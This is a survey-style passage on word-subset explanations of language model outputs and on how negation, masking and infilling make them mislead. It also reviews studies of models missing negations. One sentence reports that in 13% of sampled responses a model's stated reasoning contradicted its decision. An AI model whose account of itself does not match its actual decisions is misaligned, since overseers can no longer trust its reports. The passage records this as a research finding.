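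Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested explanation tools on neural networks that had learned logical formulas perfectly. One type of formula used only "and" and "or", which made it monotone, while another also used XOR. The table shows how often a tool's highest-scoring inputs exactly matched the relevant ones. B-ReX is a version of ReX for logical formulas.

| Tool | Formula | 3 variables | 10 variables |
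|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | "and", "or" | 77% | 66% |
| B-ReX | with XOR | 75% | 38% |
| Shapley values | "and", "or" | 70% | 49% |
| Shapley values | with XOR | 40% | 15% |

XOR reduced the accuracy of Shapley values even in the smallest formulas. B-ReX did about equally well with and without XOR at three variables, but much worse with XOR at ten. A separate test with random formulas and a different measure of error gave a similar result for these two tools. But one method that uses the network's internal gradients was slightly more accurate on the random formulas that were not monotone than on those that were. The inputs were all true-or-false values, and the experiment did not measure how often a language model's treatment of real sentences resembles XOR.

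### Searches that pass through the wrong label

A search that adds words in order of rank, as ReX does with pixels, can go wrong even when the final set is sufficient.

The invented complaint "He is never not late" means that he is always late. If "late" scores −1 and each visible negation reverses the score, the two reversals cancel, so the full sentence scores −1 and its label is "negative". "Late" alone also scores −1, and it is the only minimal sufficient set.

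The Shapley values of "never", "not" and "late" are all −1/3, so they don't determine which word to restore first. If "late" comes first, the search stops there with the right answer. If the order is "never", "late", "not", the labels after each step are "neutral", "positive" and "negative", and the search returns all three words. Any other order that doesn't start with "late" also returns all three.

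Checking the words one at a time would not reveal the mistake. Masking "never" leaves "not late", and masking "not" leaves "never late", both of which are positive. Masking "late" leaves nothing to score. Each removal loses the label, so the three-word set appears minimal. The check would have to mask both negations together to show that "late" alone was enough.

A more cautious search keeps a word only if it moves the score towards the label. This fails on "not bad" because neither word does so by itself, so the search never adds a first word.

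The method that Carter and colleagues used on images has a different weakness. At each step, it removes the part whose removal reduces confidence least. Here, a more negative total counts as greater confidence. Given "not bad, just dreadful", the method removes "not", then "bad", and correctly ends with "dreadful". But if the review is "not dreadful, just bad", and "not" changes the score of "dreadful" from −2 to +0.5, the full review scores −0.5.

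1. Removing "not" makes the total −3, the most negative result available, so "not" goes first.
2. Removing "bad" next leaves −2, while removing "dreadful" would leave −1, so "bad" goes.
3. "Dreadful" remains and becomes the explanation.

The method has dropped the reviewer's verdict and kept the word that the reviewer rejected. Choosing the minimal set with the highest confidence would give the same result, because "dreadful" alone is the more strongly negative of the two. Confidence therefore cannot distinguish a real reason from one that the text negates.

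### The cue and its scope

The negating word is called the cue, and the text whose meaning it reverses is its scope. In "not bad, just dreadful", the cue is "not" and the scope is "bad". The toy program has this scope built in, but a reader has to work it out.

Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann (2017), in *Understanding Negations in Information Processing*, point out that a negation cue can reverse one word, a phrase or a whole sentence, and that even experts often disagree about its scope. They describe simple rules that earlier programs used. One rule reverses every word in the sentence, which would turn "not bad, just dreadful" into strong praise with a total of +3. Another reverses a fixed number of words after the cue. A limit of one word works for this review but doesn't reach "bad" in "not a bad film", while a limit of three reaches it but also reverses "dreadful" in the review.

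Pröllochs and colleagues treat whether a word is negated as depending on all the words in the document and their order, so a subset of words usually lacks some of that information. The way the investigator hides words can also change which words "not" negates. In the eight cases above, a filler kept the place of each masked word, and "not" could affect only "bad". If the investigator instead deletes "bad" and closes the gap, the text becomes "not just dreadful", or "not dreadful" if "just" is deleted too. If the program then applies "not" to the next visible word that has a score, the total for "not" and "dreadful" changes from −2 to +2.

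"Dreadful" is then no longer sufficient in all eight cases. The only minimal set that is sufficient in all of them is "bad" and "dreadful" together. "Bad" is needed because it stands between "not" and "dreadful", so "not" negates "bad" instead of "dreadful". This accurately describes how the program behaves when words are deleted, but few readers would guess it from the two words alone. Halpern's fuller definition still depends on how the investigator produces the alternative texts.

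A real language model may follow neither version of the rule. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that models with downloadable weights often answer negated questions wrongly even though they contain components that process negation correctly.

### Other words that change how a text reads

Many expressions besides "not" can leave a misleading excerpt with the right label. The reviews in this table are invented.

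| Expression | Review | Label | Excerpt that may keep the label | What the excerpt leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hardly" | "Hardly clever, but great fun." | positive | "clever" | The reviewer denies it. |
| "if" | "It would be perfect if it were shorter, but I enjoyed it." | positive | "perfect" | The film is not shorter. |
| "used to" | "The staff used to be rude. Now they ignore you." | negative | "rude" | The rudeness is in the past. |
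| quotation | "Critics called it 'unwatchable'. It's watchable, but dull." | negative | "unwatchable" | The reviewer disagrees. |
| pronoun | "I threw out my old kettle because it leaked. The new one is too noisy." | negative | "it leaked" | "It" is the old kettle. |

Some of these expressions affect the meaning without reversing it. "If" makes a statement conditional, "used to" moves it into the past, and the pronoun determines which kettle leaked. A repair that dealt only with negation cues would miss most of these expressions.

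Two negatives also don't always cancel. They do in "never not late", which means "always late", but "not unkind" is usually fainter praise than "kind". Because "un-" is part of a word, an investigator can mask it separately only if the model splits it into its own token.

Irony may reverse the meaning of a text without any single word marking the reversal. In "Wonderful. My third replacement this month", a reader recognises the complaint because frequent replacements are a bad sign, which makes "wonderful" hard to take literally. Part of this evidence is general knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Masking can show that the second sentence matters, but it can't isolate a word that acts as "not".

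An instruction can have the widest scope, because it can reverse the correct answer for every review that follows it. Suppose a prompt begins, "Answer 'positive' for complaints and 'negative' for praise", and the review is a complaint. If the investigator is free to mask the instruction, a minimal set for the answer "positive" may have to include both the instruction and the complaint. If K contains only prompts with the instruction in place, the complaint is enough, just as someone who already knew that lightning had struck the wet forest needed to hear only about the match. An explanation that leaves out the instruction suits the developer who wrote it, but it would mislead a user who never saw it and wonders why a complaint came back as "positive".

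### Are words less independent than pixels?

The assumption of causal independence does not cause these failures. It requires only that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Replacing "not" with a filler does not change the word "bad", even though the meaning of "bad" depends on its neighbours.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, supports this view. He represents a user's whole prompt as a single root variable, meaning one with no causes inside the model. Giving each token its own variable goes further than he does, but seems safe when the investigator replaces tokens directly. If the investigator instead deletes characters and lets the model divide the text into tokens again, neighbouring tokens may change too, so the investigator needs more care before treating the tokens as independent.

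Correlations between words are no more of an obstacle than correlations between pixels. Removing "not" may change the model's internal representation of "bad", but that change is part of computing the output, so it belongs in the output's equation and does not make one input a cause of another.

Independence fails for text that the model writes itself. Beckers describes how a model adds each token it generates to the sequence and uses the longer sequence to generate the next, so every new token depends on the earlier ones. A model that samples its answers at random can also give different labels for the same prompt. He notes that setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the model at least approximately deterministic, and comparing the probabilities of the labels also avoids the problem.

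Chockler and Halpern's theorem therefore still holds for a fixed prompt and a deterministic label, provided its other conditions are met. A set that is sufficient in every context must contain part of an actual cause. "Bad" is not a counterexample, because it is sufficient in the blank context but not in every context.

The term 2nb causes the problem. An investigator can set n and b separately, but their effects interact. "Not" alone contributes 0 and "bad" alone contributes −1, yet together they contribute +1 instead of the sum, −1. This interaction matters more than the loss of monotonicity.

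Suppose a program adds up fixed word scores, with no interactions between words: −1 for "bad", −2 for "dreadful" and +2 for "lovely". The text "bad, dreadful, lovely" totals −1, so its label is "negative". "Bad" alone is sufficient for that label, but adding "lovely" makes the label "positive", so sufficiency is still not monotone. However, each word shifts the total in the same direction in every subset. A minimal set for "negative" can never include "lovely", because removing it would make the total more negative. Every word in such a set therefore supports the label in the full text, which is not guaranteed when words interact.

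A set can be incomplete even when its direction is reliable. Camburu and colleagues give the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" to a program that adds up the scores for all three aspects. The good smell (+0.6) and the bad taste (−0.6) cancel, so the total equals the appearance score of 1. The minimal sufficient set, "amazing" and "appearance", is correct, but a reader who saw only that set would not know that the program had also counted a complaint about the taste.

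### The medium and the task

One part of a picture can also reverse the meaning of the rest. A sign with a cigarette usually marks a place where people may smoke, but a red line through the cigarette means that smoking is banned. Whether this matters to a minimal explanation depends on what the classifier has to decide.

| Input | Label names the subject | Label says whether smoking is allowed |
|---|---|---|
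| Sign with a crossed-out cigarette | The cigarette is enough. | The explanation needs the cigarette and the line. |
| The words "No smoking" | "Smoking" is enough. | The explanation needs both words. |

The picture and the text behave alike when the task is the same. In both, the sign's subject is easy to name because the negation does not change it, but deciding what the sign permits requires the negation. Much of the contrast between images and text may therefore come from the tasks usually chosen for each. The photographs in the ReX experiments were mostly labelled by object, while a sentiment label depends on what the writer asserts about the object.

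Medical scans provide a less artificial case. A search has nothing to locate when the label is "no tumour", so Chockler and Halpern propose explaining it with a net of healthy pixels whose gaps are too small for a tumour to fit through. Chen says ReX can return such a grid, although Chockler and Halpern wrote in the same year that no existing tool could explain an absence. Whether or not a tool can produce it, the explanation has to span the whole region where a tumour might be, whereas a small patch can identify a ladybug.

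Text and images still differ somewhat in this respect. Chockler and Halpern construct an image classifier whose label depends mainly on whether the number of zero-valued pixels is even or odd, to show that a pixel can pass a test of probable sufficiency yet almost never be part of an actual cause. They call the example somewhat contrived and doubt that independent pixels cause many interesting problems of this sort. Their doubt seems fair for photographs, where changing one pixel rarely reverses the label. In English, whether "never not late" is a complaint similarly depends on whether the number of negations is even or odd, and a reversal often depends on a single short word.

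Changing the task while keeping the same text can separate the two influences. If the task accounts for most of the difficulty, minimal sets should mislead much less often when a model identifies a review's topic than when it judges whether the same review is favourable.

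## How do language models handle negation?

Language models often give the same answer whether or not a question contains "not". Suppose a model answers "Madrid" to the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the words "capital of Spain" produce the same answer by themselves, a minimal explanation will leave out "not". If the model ignored the word, that explanation is faithful, and the omission helps to reveal the model's mistake.

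The toy program that labelled "not bad, just dreadful" did use "not", but the explanation didn't show this. Someone who sees only the words in an explanation can't tell the two cases apart. A simple check is to delete "not" from the full text and see whether the model's answer changes, or the probabilities it gives to each answer.

- If the probabilities hardly move, the model probably ignored "not", and the explanation should leave it out.
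- If the answer changes, "not" is a necessary set, and an explanation without it omits something that decided the answer.
- If the probabilities move but the answer stays the same, the model used "not" but other words outweighed it. An explanation without "not" is then right about what was enough for the answer, but incomplete about what the model used.

Experiments on the insides of models suggest that the third case is common.

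### Early tests and their material

BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, seemed to ignore negation completely in simple sentences. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) compared the probabilities BERT gave to true and false endings. For sentences such as "A robin is a ___", BERT always gave the true ending, "bird", a higher probability than a false one such as "tree". For the negated versions, such as "A robin is not a ___", it always gave the same endings the higher probability, although they were now false.

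BERT did much better on a few sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger of two versions gave a higher probability to the true ending in all the natural negated sentences. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training data, so this success may not show a general ability to handle "not".

The datasets that researchers used to train and test language models rarely required them to handle negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight of these datasets in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. In seven, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained negation, compared with 23–30% in general English. They then checked by hand whether removing each negation would change the right answer. In three datasets of questions and sentence pairs, it made no difference in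 more than 95% of cases. In a dataset of film reviews, it made no difference in 63%.

Together, the two figures for film reviews mean that a negation decides the right label in only about 6% of the sentences. An explanation method that always dropped "not" could therefore do well on average in such a collection. Hossain and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each collection. On film reviews, it scored 0.95 out of 1 when the negation was unimportant and 0.86 when it was important. The gap was larger when the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, with scores of 0.92 and 0.67.

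### How often do current models miss a negation?

Newer models still miss many negations. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of questions or unfinished sentences that differ only by a "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model got the original right, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated version. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage, for four of the eight models. Each figure for a type of question averages the results from two collections.

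| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions | Questions about images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 35% | 59% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 51% | 71% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 57% | 75% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 30% | text only | 29% |

Giving a different answer should be easy, since almost any other city would do for the question about Spain. When the models changed their answers, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city. The open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although knowing the capital of Spain ought to make it easier to name a city that isn't the capital.

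Some of these failures may be reasonable. Someone who reads "What is not the capital of India?" might assume it contains a typo and answer "New Delhi". The test therefore measures how models treat an odd question as well as whether they can process "not".

A similar doubt applies to a result in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). The paper gave 29 models a short premise and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one comparison, half of the questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", as in "Is it incorrect that", and the other half used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78% of the first type correctly but 21% of the second. Across all the models, accuracy fell from 52% to 34%.

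In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the answer "yes". A model will therefore answer "yes" whether it ignores "not" or treats the question as rhetorical. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" 66% of the time. This ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, makes the result weak evidence that models ignore "not".

The evidence is clearer for plain statements. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) found that open-source models disagreed with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time. The models most likely objected to robbery and missed the negation, although the paper treats their answers as endorsing robbery. They endorsed only 29% of the actions when the statement said "should", so a model that ignored "NOT" would disagree with the negated statements about 71% of the time, not far from 80%. If so, a faithful explanation of their disagreement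 would include "rob the store" and leave out "NOT". Commercial models did much better on the negated statements.

A model can also react too strongly to a negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) introduces a measure that distinguishes overreacting to a negation from ignoring it. So an explanation that includes "not" doesn't prove that the model understood the negation. The paper also found that in 13% of the responses its human coders examined, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision, which is another reason not to rely on a model's account of itself.

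Models that handle both pictures and text have the same trouble with negated questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions in *NegVQA*. The best model scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 89% on a sample of the negated questions. In some model families, medium-sized models did worse than small ones, while the largest did better than the medium-sized ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that ignores "not" chooses the wrong answer more reliably as it gets better at the original question.

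In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) also found that models often performed no better than chance when they had to find pictures or choose captions from negated descriptions. The pictures in these tests contain no negation, and the difficulty comes from the words. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, both commercial models changed their answers more often for questions about images than for questions about text, though the questions also differed in other ways.

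None of these studies includes the strongest public models of late 2026. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so their figures are for quick answers. Reasoning would plausibly help, because a model that first writes "I need a city that is not the capital" has restated the negation in its own words. But these results don't measure how much it helps or how often the best models still fail.

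### Negation in instructions and long prompts

An instruction can ask for the same thing with or without a negation, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and counted the words. The table shows how often eleven models complied with five versions of the instruction, where N is a number.

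| Instruction | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

Negation can't be the whole explanation, since the last two instructions each contain two negative expressions and worked almost as well as the first. Zhan and colleagues also tested positive instructions with different wording on nine models. The original instruction worked 54.9% of the time, a longer one 48.2%, and one that ended "should be exactly N" only 36.7%. They conclude that length, the position of the number, and negation all contribute.

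The results also fit a simpler pattern, in which the instructions with high compliance all contain the phrase "exactly N words" and the ones with low compliance don't. A model that responded to this phrase but not to "Do not fail to" would comply just as often as one that processed the two negatives as cancelling, so the compliance rates can't show which kind of processing took place. A minimal explanation probably couldn't either, because it would contain only the phrase in both cases, as it contained only "late" for "He is never not late".

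Prohibitions are also difficult because telling a model what to avoid puts the forbidden word in the prompt. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues told models not to mention something, added unrelated text, and measured how strongly the forbidden word came back. It came back immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when the added text was longer or rich in meaning. Repetition, however, helped the models suppress the word.

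Unrelated text can weaken an instruction, so masking that text to find a minimal explanation may make the instruction work again. The explanation will then describe a shorter prompt that the model handles differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes between understanding a prohibition and obeying it. The models it tested partly suppressed forbidden words, which is a sign of comprehension, but they did not always comply.

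### Where does "not" act inside a model?

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information between token positions, while MLPs transform the information at each position. To find out where "not" has an effect, researchers can swap activations between two sentences, a technique called activation patching.

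1. Run the model on the affirmative sentence and save the activations at one place.
2. Run it on the negated sentence, but put the saved activations in the same place.
3. Check whether the output moves towards the answer for the affirmative sentence.

If it does, the original activations at that place carried some of the effect of "not". This is an intervention, like taking the match away from the arsonist, but on a variable inside the model.

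*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a small, old model, and the results pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation in the researchers' own sentences, but slightly more sensitive in an outside collection of 360 pairs. The researchers attribute the reversal to differences between the two sets of sentences. It could also mean that these heads affect the output without being specific to negation.

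*How Language Models Process Negation* provides stronger evidence. Its 648 pairs of prompts included ones like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", each with one right and one wrong answer. Six open models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. However, adding the negation moved their preferences in the right direction for 95–98% of the pairs. In most failures, then, the models had not ignored "not". It had moved the probabilities without moving them far enough. (The figure counts any movement, however small, so it doesn't show how strongly the models reacted.)

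When the researchers then blocked the attention heads in the later layers from bringing in information from other words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They conclude that these heads promote words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian", and override the earlier processing.

They also followed "not" through the layers of two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about "not" reached the negated word by about layer 4. Around layer 14, attention heads carried a combined meaning to the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained "not gas", the output of these heads favoured the word "solid". Words related to the negated phrase appeared in the heads' output for more than 80% of the prompts, and signs that the heads were suppressing the original word appeared for more than 30%. The test was lenient because one related word among the top ten from any of several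 layers was enough.

Yoon and colleagues found a somewhat different process in Gemma 3 12B. "Not" had little direct effect on the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It acted mostly through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". One attention head that helps retrieve the original answer then attended less to words like "Spain". Its attention to them fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation successfully, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Certain MLP neurons also promoted a default alternative, such as "Paris", regardless of which answer the model had to avoid.

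In this real model, "not" changes how much "Spain" contributes, which is the kind of interaction that the term 2nb represented in the toy program. This also suggests why masking is risky, since masking "the capital of" may also remove the main route by which "not" affects the answer.

The two studies disagree about why models fail. *How Language Models Process Negation* attributes the failures to later heads overriding a working process, while Yoon and colleagues say the process itself is often too weak. Both could be right, since a correction strong enough on its own can still be overridden by a stronger shortcut. As evidence for their view, Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation caused in the selected neurons in cases where the model had repeated its answer. The model then repeated its answer in only 59% of those cases.

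Training can repair much of the weakness with negation. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make stronger corrections when it was more confident, it changed its answer for 97% of negated questions like those in its training, up from 58%. On five other collections, the figure rose from 47% to 85%. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on two negation tests after training on examples of the same kind. An explanation that correctly omits "not" for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later version.

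### Testing a simple account of the whole process

Activation patching can show where "not" matters without showing what the model computes there. Causal abstraction goes further by testing whether a small causal model, written in terms people understand, describes what the network does. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

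For short reviews, a researcher might propose two variables. W is 1 if the main word is favourable, and N is 1 if the text negates it. The label is "positive" if exactly one of them is 1. The researcher can test this account by running the network on "not good" and "bad", which are both negative. If some part of the network's activations represents N, copying that part from "bad" into the run on "not good" should remove the negation but keep the favourable word, so the label should become "positive". Neither text has that label, so the change can't come from copying the other text's answer.

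The researcher repeats such swaps with many pairs and counts how often the network gives the label the small model predicts. The part to swap may be a mixture of many numbers in the activations, so Distributed Alignment Search looks for a mixture that makes the swaps work. Yoon and colleagues used it to find one part that represents the kind of answer and another that represents the preference among answers of that kind. Negation changed the second part but left the first largely intact, which fits the finding that models usually replace one city with another.

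Some evidence suggests that accounts of this kind hold for new inputs. Huang and colleagues used internal variables found by these methods to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. Their best method improved on earlier ones by about 14% on a standard measure. However, none of their five tasks tested negation. Researchers also usually have to propose the small causal model themselves, so the search can't test the right one if nobody thinks of it.

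### Are internal explanations better than word subsets?

Internal explanations can show that "not" changed the role of another word, which a list of sufficient words can't show. They can also reveal a negation that the model used but outweighed. And they can be based on comparing two ordinary sentences, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird", without removing or masking words in either.

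Swapping activations between sentences doesn't entirely avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. Placing activations from one sentence into the middle of another can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, much as masking can produce an image unlike any photograph. The outcome may then depend partly on the swap itself.

Internal explanations also tend to be large. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues needed 3,533 neurons, the top 1% of those they ranked, to account for 40% of the measured effect in favour of the new answer. Most of these neurons have no obvious meaning by themselves. *How Language Models Process Negation* tried to break activations into simpler, interpretable features. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and could interpret only 13, spread over 8 prompts. A word subset is far easier to read because it consists of words.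 One response is to explain outputs with human concepts instead of neurons, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

The studies also describe average behavior over many similar prompts, while a minimal explanation concerns one output. *How Language Models Process Negation* covers only explicit cues such as "not" and leaves out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Its account may not apply to a particular review that says "hardly clever" or relies on irony.

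The greatest practical limit is that swapping activations requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind most commercial models don't provide. Yoon and colleagues could test GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 only through their inputs and outputs, and studied the internals of four open models. It is still possible to delete "not" from a commercial model's input and run the text again. But if the company reveals only the answer and not its probability, this test can't show whether the model ignored "not" or used it but gave other words more weight.

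## Which other texts should a set of words be tested against?

Investigators who can only send text to a model must choose what replaces the words they hide. The same set of words may preserve the model's answer with one kind of replacement but not another. In Halpern's definition, this choice determines the context set K, the collection of alternative inputs in which those words must preserve the answer.

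Suppose a classifier labels the review "the food was really good" as "positive", and an investigator wants to know whether "good" is sufficient for that label. The table compares four ways to treat the other words.

| Replacement for the other words | A text the investigator would test | What "sufficient" means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | "good" | The words give the label when they are the whole text. | Words that were far apart become neighbours. |
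| Mask tokens | four mask tokens, then "good" | The words give the label among blanks. | The model may never have learned to treat the token as a blank. |
| Likely words from a language model | "the service was very good" | The words usually give the label in plausible texts. | The filler may restore a hidden word, and it may seldom include a negation. |
| Every possible word | "the food was not good" and all other completions | The words guarantee the label. | The set may grow to nearly the whole text. |

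Deleting the other words gives one alternative text, and so does replacing them with mask tokens, as in the single-context definition that ReX uses for images. Replacing them with likely words or unrestricted completions gives many texts, so the investigator must also decide whether the label has to stay the same in all of them or only in most.

### Deleting or masking the other words

Researchers often measure sufficiency on a scale instead of checking only whether the label stays the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the standard score, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced. The score is the model's confidence in its original label given the full text, minus its confidence in that label given only the selected words, and lower is better. If the confidence is 0.95 for the whole review and 0.90 for "good" alone, the score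 is 0.05.

A high score can mean that the selected words lack information the prediction depends on, or that the model handles the text poorly because it is unlike any in its training data. A low score is also ambiguous, because an odd fragment may shift the prediction towards the original label by accident.

Whether a mask token is a neutral filler depends on the model's training. BERT was trained to fill in mask tokens, but most models that generate text one token at a time were not trained with them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses mask tokens with large language models and describes the method as free of distortions from unfamiliar input. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids them for these models because the outputs are degenerate. Avoiding them seems right unless someone has checked how the particular model handles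 the token.

The prompt-sensitivity paper gives the example of masking "green" in "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Masking "green" also changes how "hand" reads, much as masking "not" changes how "bad" reads, and this would happen even with a perfectly neutral filler.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs. If someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains its answers by masking, every explanation compares the model's answer for a word with its answer for a mask token. The sentiment training contained no mask tokens, so the answer for the mask token depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training. Readers expect the explanation to show what the model learned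 from its data, but it partly reflects these accidents.

The explanation can describe the model's behaviour correctly and still mislead people about what the model has learned. Hase and colleagues accept that, for one trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output.

To find out which replacements disturb a model least, researchers trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, removed random words in five ways and measured the fall in accuracy. Mask tokens and a method that makes the model ignore the hidden positions both did well. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words and closing the gaps was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method. Averaging over likely replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its texts look more natural. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because a natural replacement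 such as "bad" for "good" can change the correct label, and a model that follows the change is then counted as wrong.

Their main remedy was to train models on texts with random words removed, alongside the originals. Accuracy on such texts rose by up to 22.9 points, at an average cost of 0.7 points on ordinary ones. (Sufficient subset training, a related idea, teaches a model to return a sufficient set along with its answer.)

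After this training, good small sets were harder to find on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For ordinary models, the best sets from a random search averaged −1.5 points, so the models were slightly more confident without the other words. For the retrained models, the average was 15.4. Some of the small sets for ordinary models therefore probably worked only because the text was strange, although the retrained models may just need more words.

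Unfamiliar text is a greater problem for minimal sets than for tools that hide one word at a time. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 points on three tasks, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. A minimal set often leaves out far more than half the words. The problem persists with newer models, and Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, still call it a major concern for tests that judge explanations by editing inputs.

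### Filling the gaps with likely words

A language model can fill the gaps with words that suit the rest of the sentence. Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed this in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) because a fixed filler produces sentences unlike the training data. Their method hides one word, uses BERT to predict which words could replace it, and averages the classifier's predictions over those candidates, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

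The problem is that BERT often guesses the hidden word. Pham and colleagues found that its first guess was the original word in 49%, 60% and 65% of cases in three collections. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so hiding the word changed almost nothing and its importance score was near zero. The score stayed near zero in all three tests where the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which shows that it depended on how easily BERT could guess "hot" and hardly at all on the classifier.

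Kim and colleagues originally tested the BERT method by replacing important words with BERT's suggestions, which is also how the method works. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with two tests. The BERT method did better when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, but simple deletion did better when the test deleted them. An explanation can look better merely because the test hides words in the same way as the method that produced it.

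Infilling was more useful when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues added it to LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. The resulting scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrained the classifier without the highest-scoring words, but they did not match the words people marked as important any better.

A set of words can count as sufficient without the most important word if a language model fills in the missing words and often guesses something similar. Suppose the text is "the food was really good", and the model completes "the food was really" with praise 80% of the time. The set "the, food, was, really" then keeps the positive label in 80% of the completed texts, so it counts as sufficient without "good" if the investigator requires only 75%.

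Basu and Chakraborty draw replacement words from other texts and exclude words that point to a particular label. In their example, the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text scores 0.50. With the other words deleted, "gorgeous" and "seductive" score 0.72, so they keep (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the difference. When replacement words fill the gaps, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61, and the share falls to 39%. The two words beat 92% of random sets of the same size when the other words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced.

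Excluding words tied to a label keeps the filler neutral, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because words like "terrible" never replace the hidden words.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven fairly small language models on four English tasks. Each explanation was the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, so the sets were not minimal, but the choice of replacement affected them in the same way. The table shows two results for attention-based rankings on a task about how two sentences are related.

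| Model | Random sets beaten, other words deleted | Random sets beaten, other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2, the same explanations looked good under deletion and worse than random under replacement. Across 28 combinations of model and task, switching methods moved five across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher figures on short texts, but replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews.

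Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting an explanation more when they agree. This is sensible, although two methods that leave out negations could agree and still be wrong. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds that explanations should be compared only when the replacements are identical.

### Allowing every completion

The strictest test allows any word in place of each hidden word. If the classifier labels text as a person would, "good" alone is not sufficient for "positive", because one completion is "the food was not good". "Was really good" is not sufficient either, because the two hidden words before it could be "hardly anything".

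Changing one word at a time shows which words the set needs:

- "the" could become "no", as in "no food was really good";
- "was" could become "wasn't", as in "the food wasn't really good";
- "really" could become "not", as in "the food was not good";
- "good" could become "bad", as in "the food was really bad".

Each change makes the review negative, so every sufficient set must contain all four words. A sufficient set can omit only "food", assuming that any single word between "the" and "was" names something the reviewer praises. The minimal set is therefore "the, was, really, good", four of the five words.

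Only the missing word identifies what the review is about. "Good" is in the set because it expresses praise, while "the", "was" and "really" are there because they fill places where a negation could go. If a model ignored negation, some of those three words might not be needed, so a worse model could have a shorter explanation.

This definition is monotone. Every text that contains "the, was, really, good, food" in the right places also contains "the, was, really, good", so adding "food" to the set can't introduce a new failure. A search can therefore start with the full text, drop words one at a time and stop at a minimal set.

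Testing every completion directly is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the four places before "good" have about 8 × 10¹⁷ completions. For small networks, verification programs can sometimes prove that the label never changes, without running the network on every completion.

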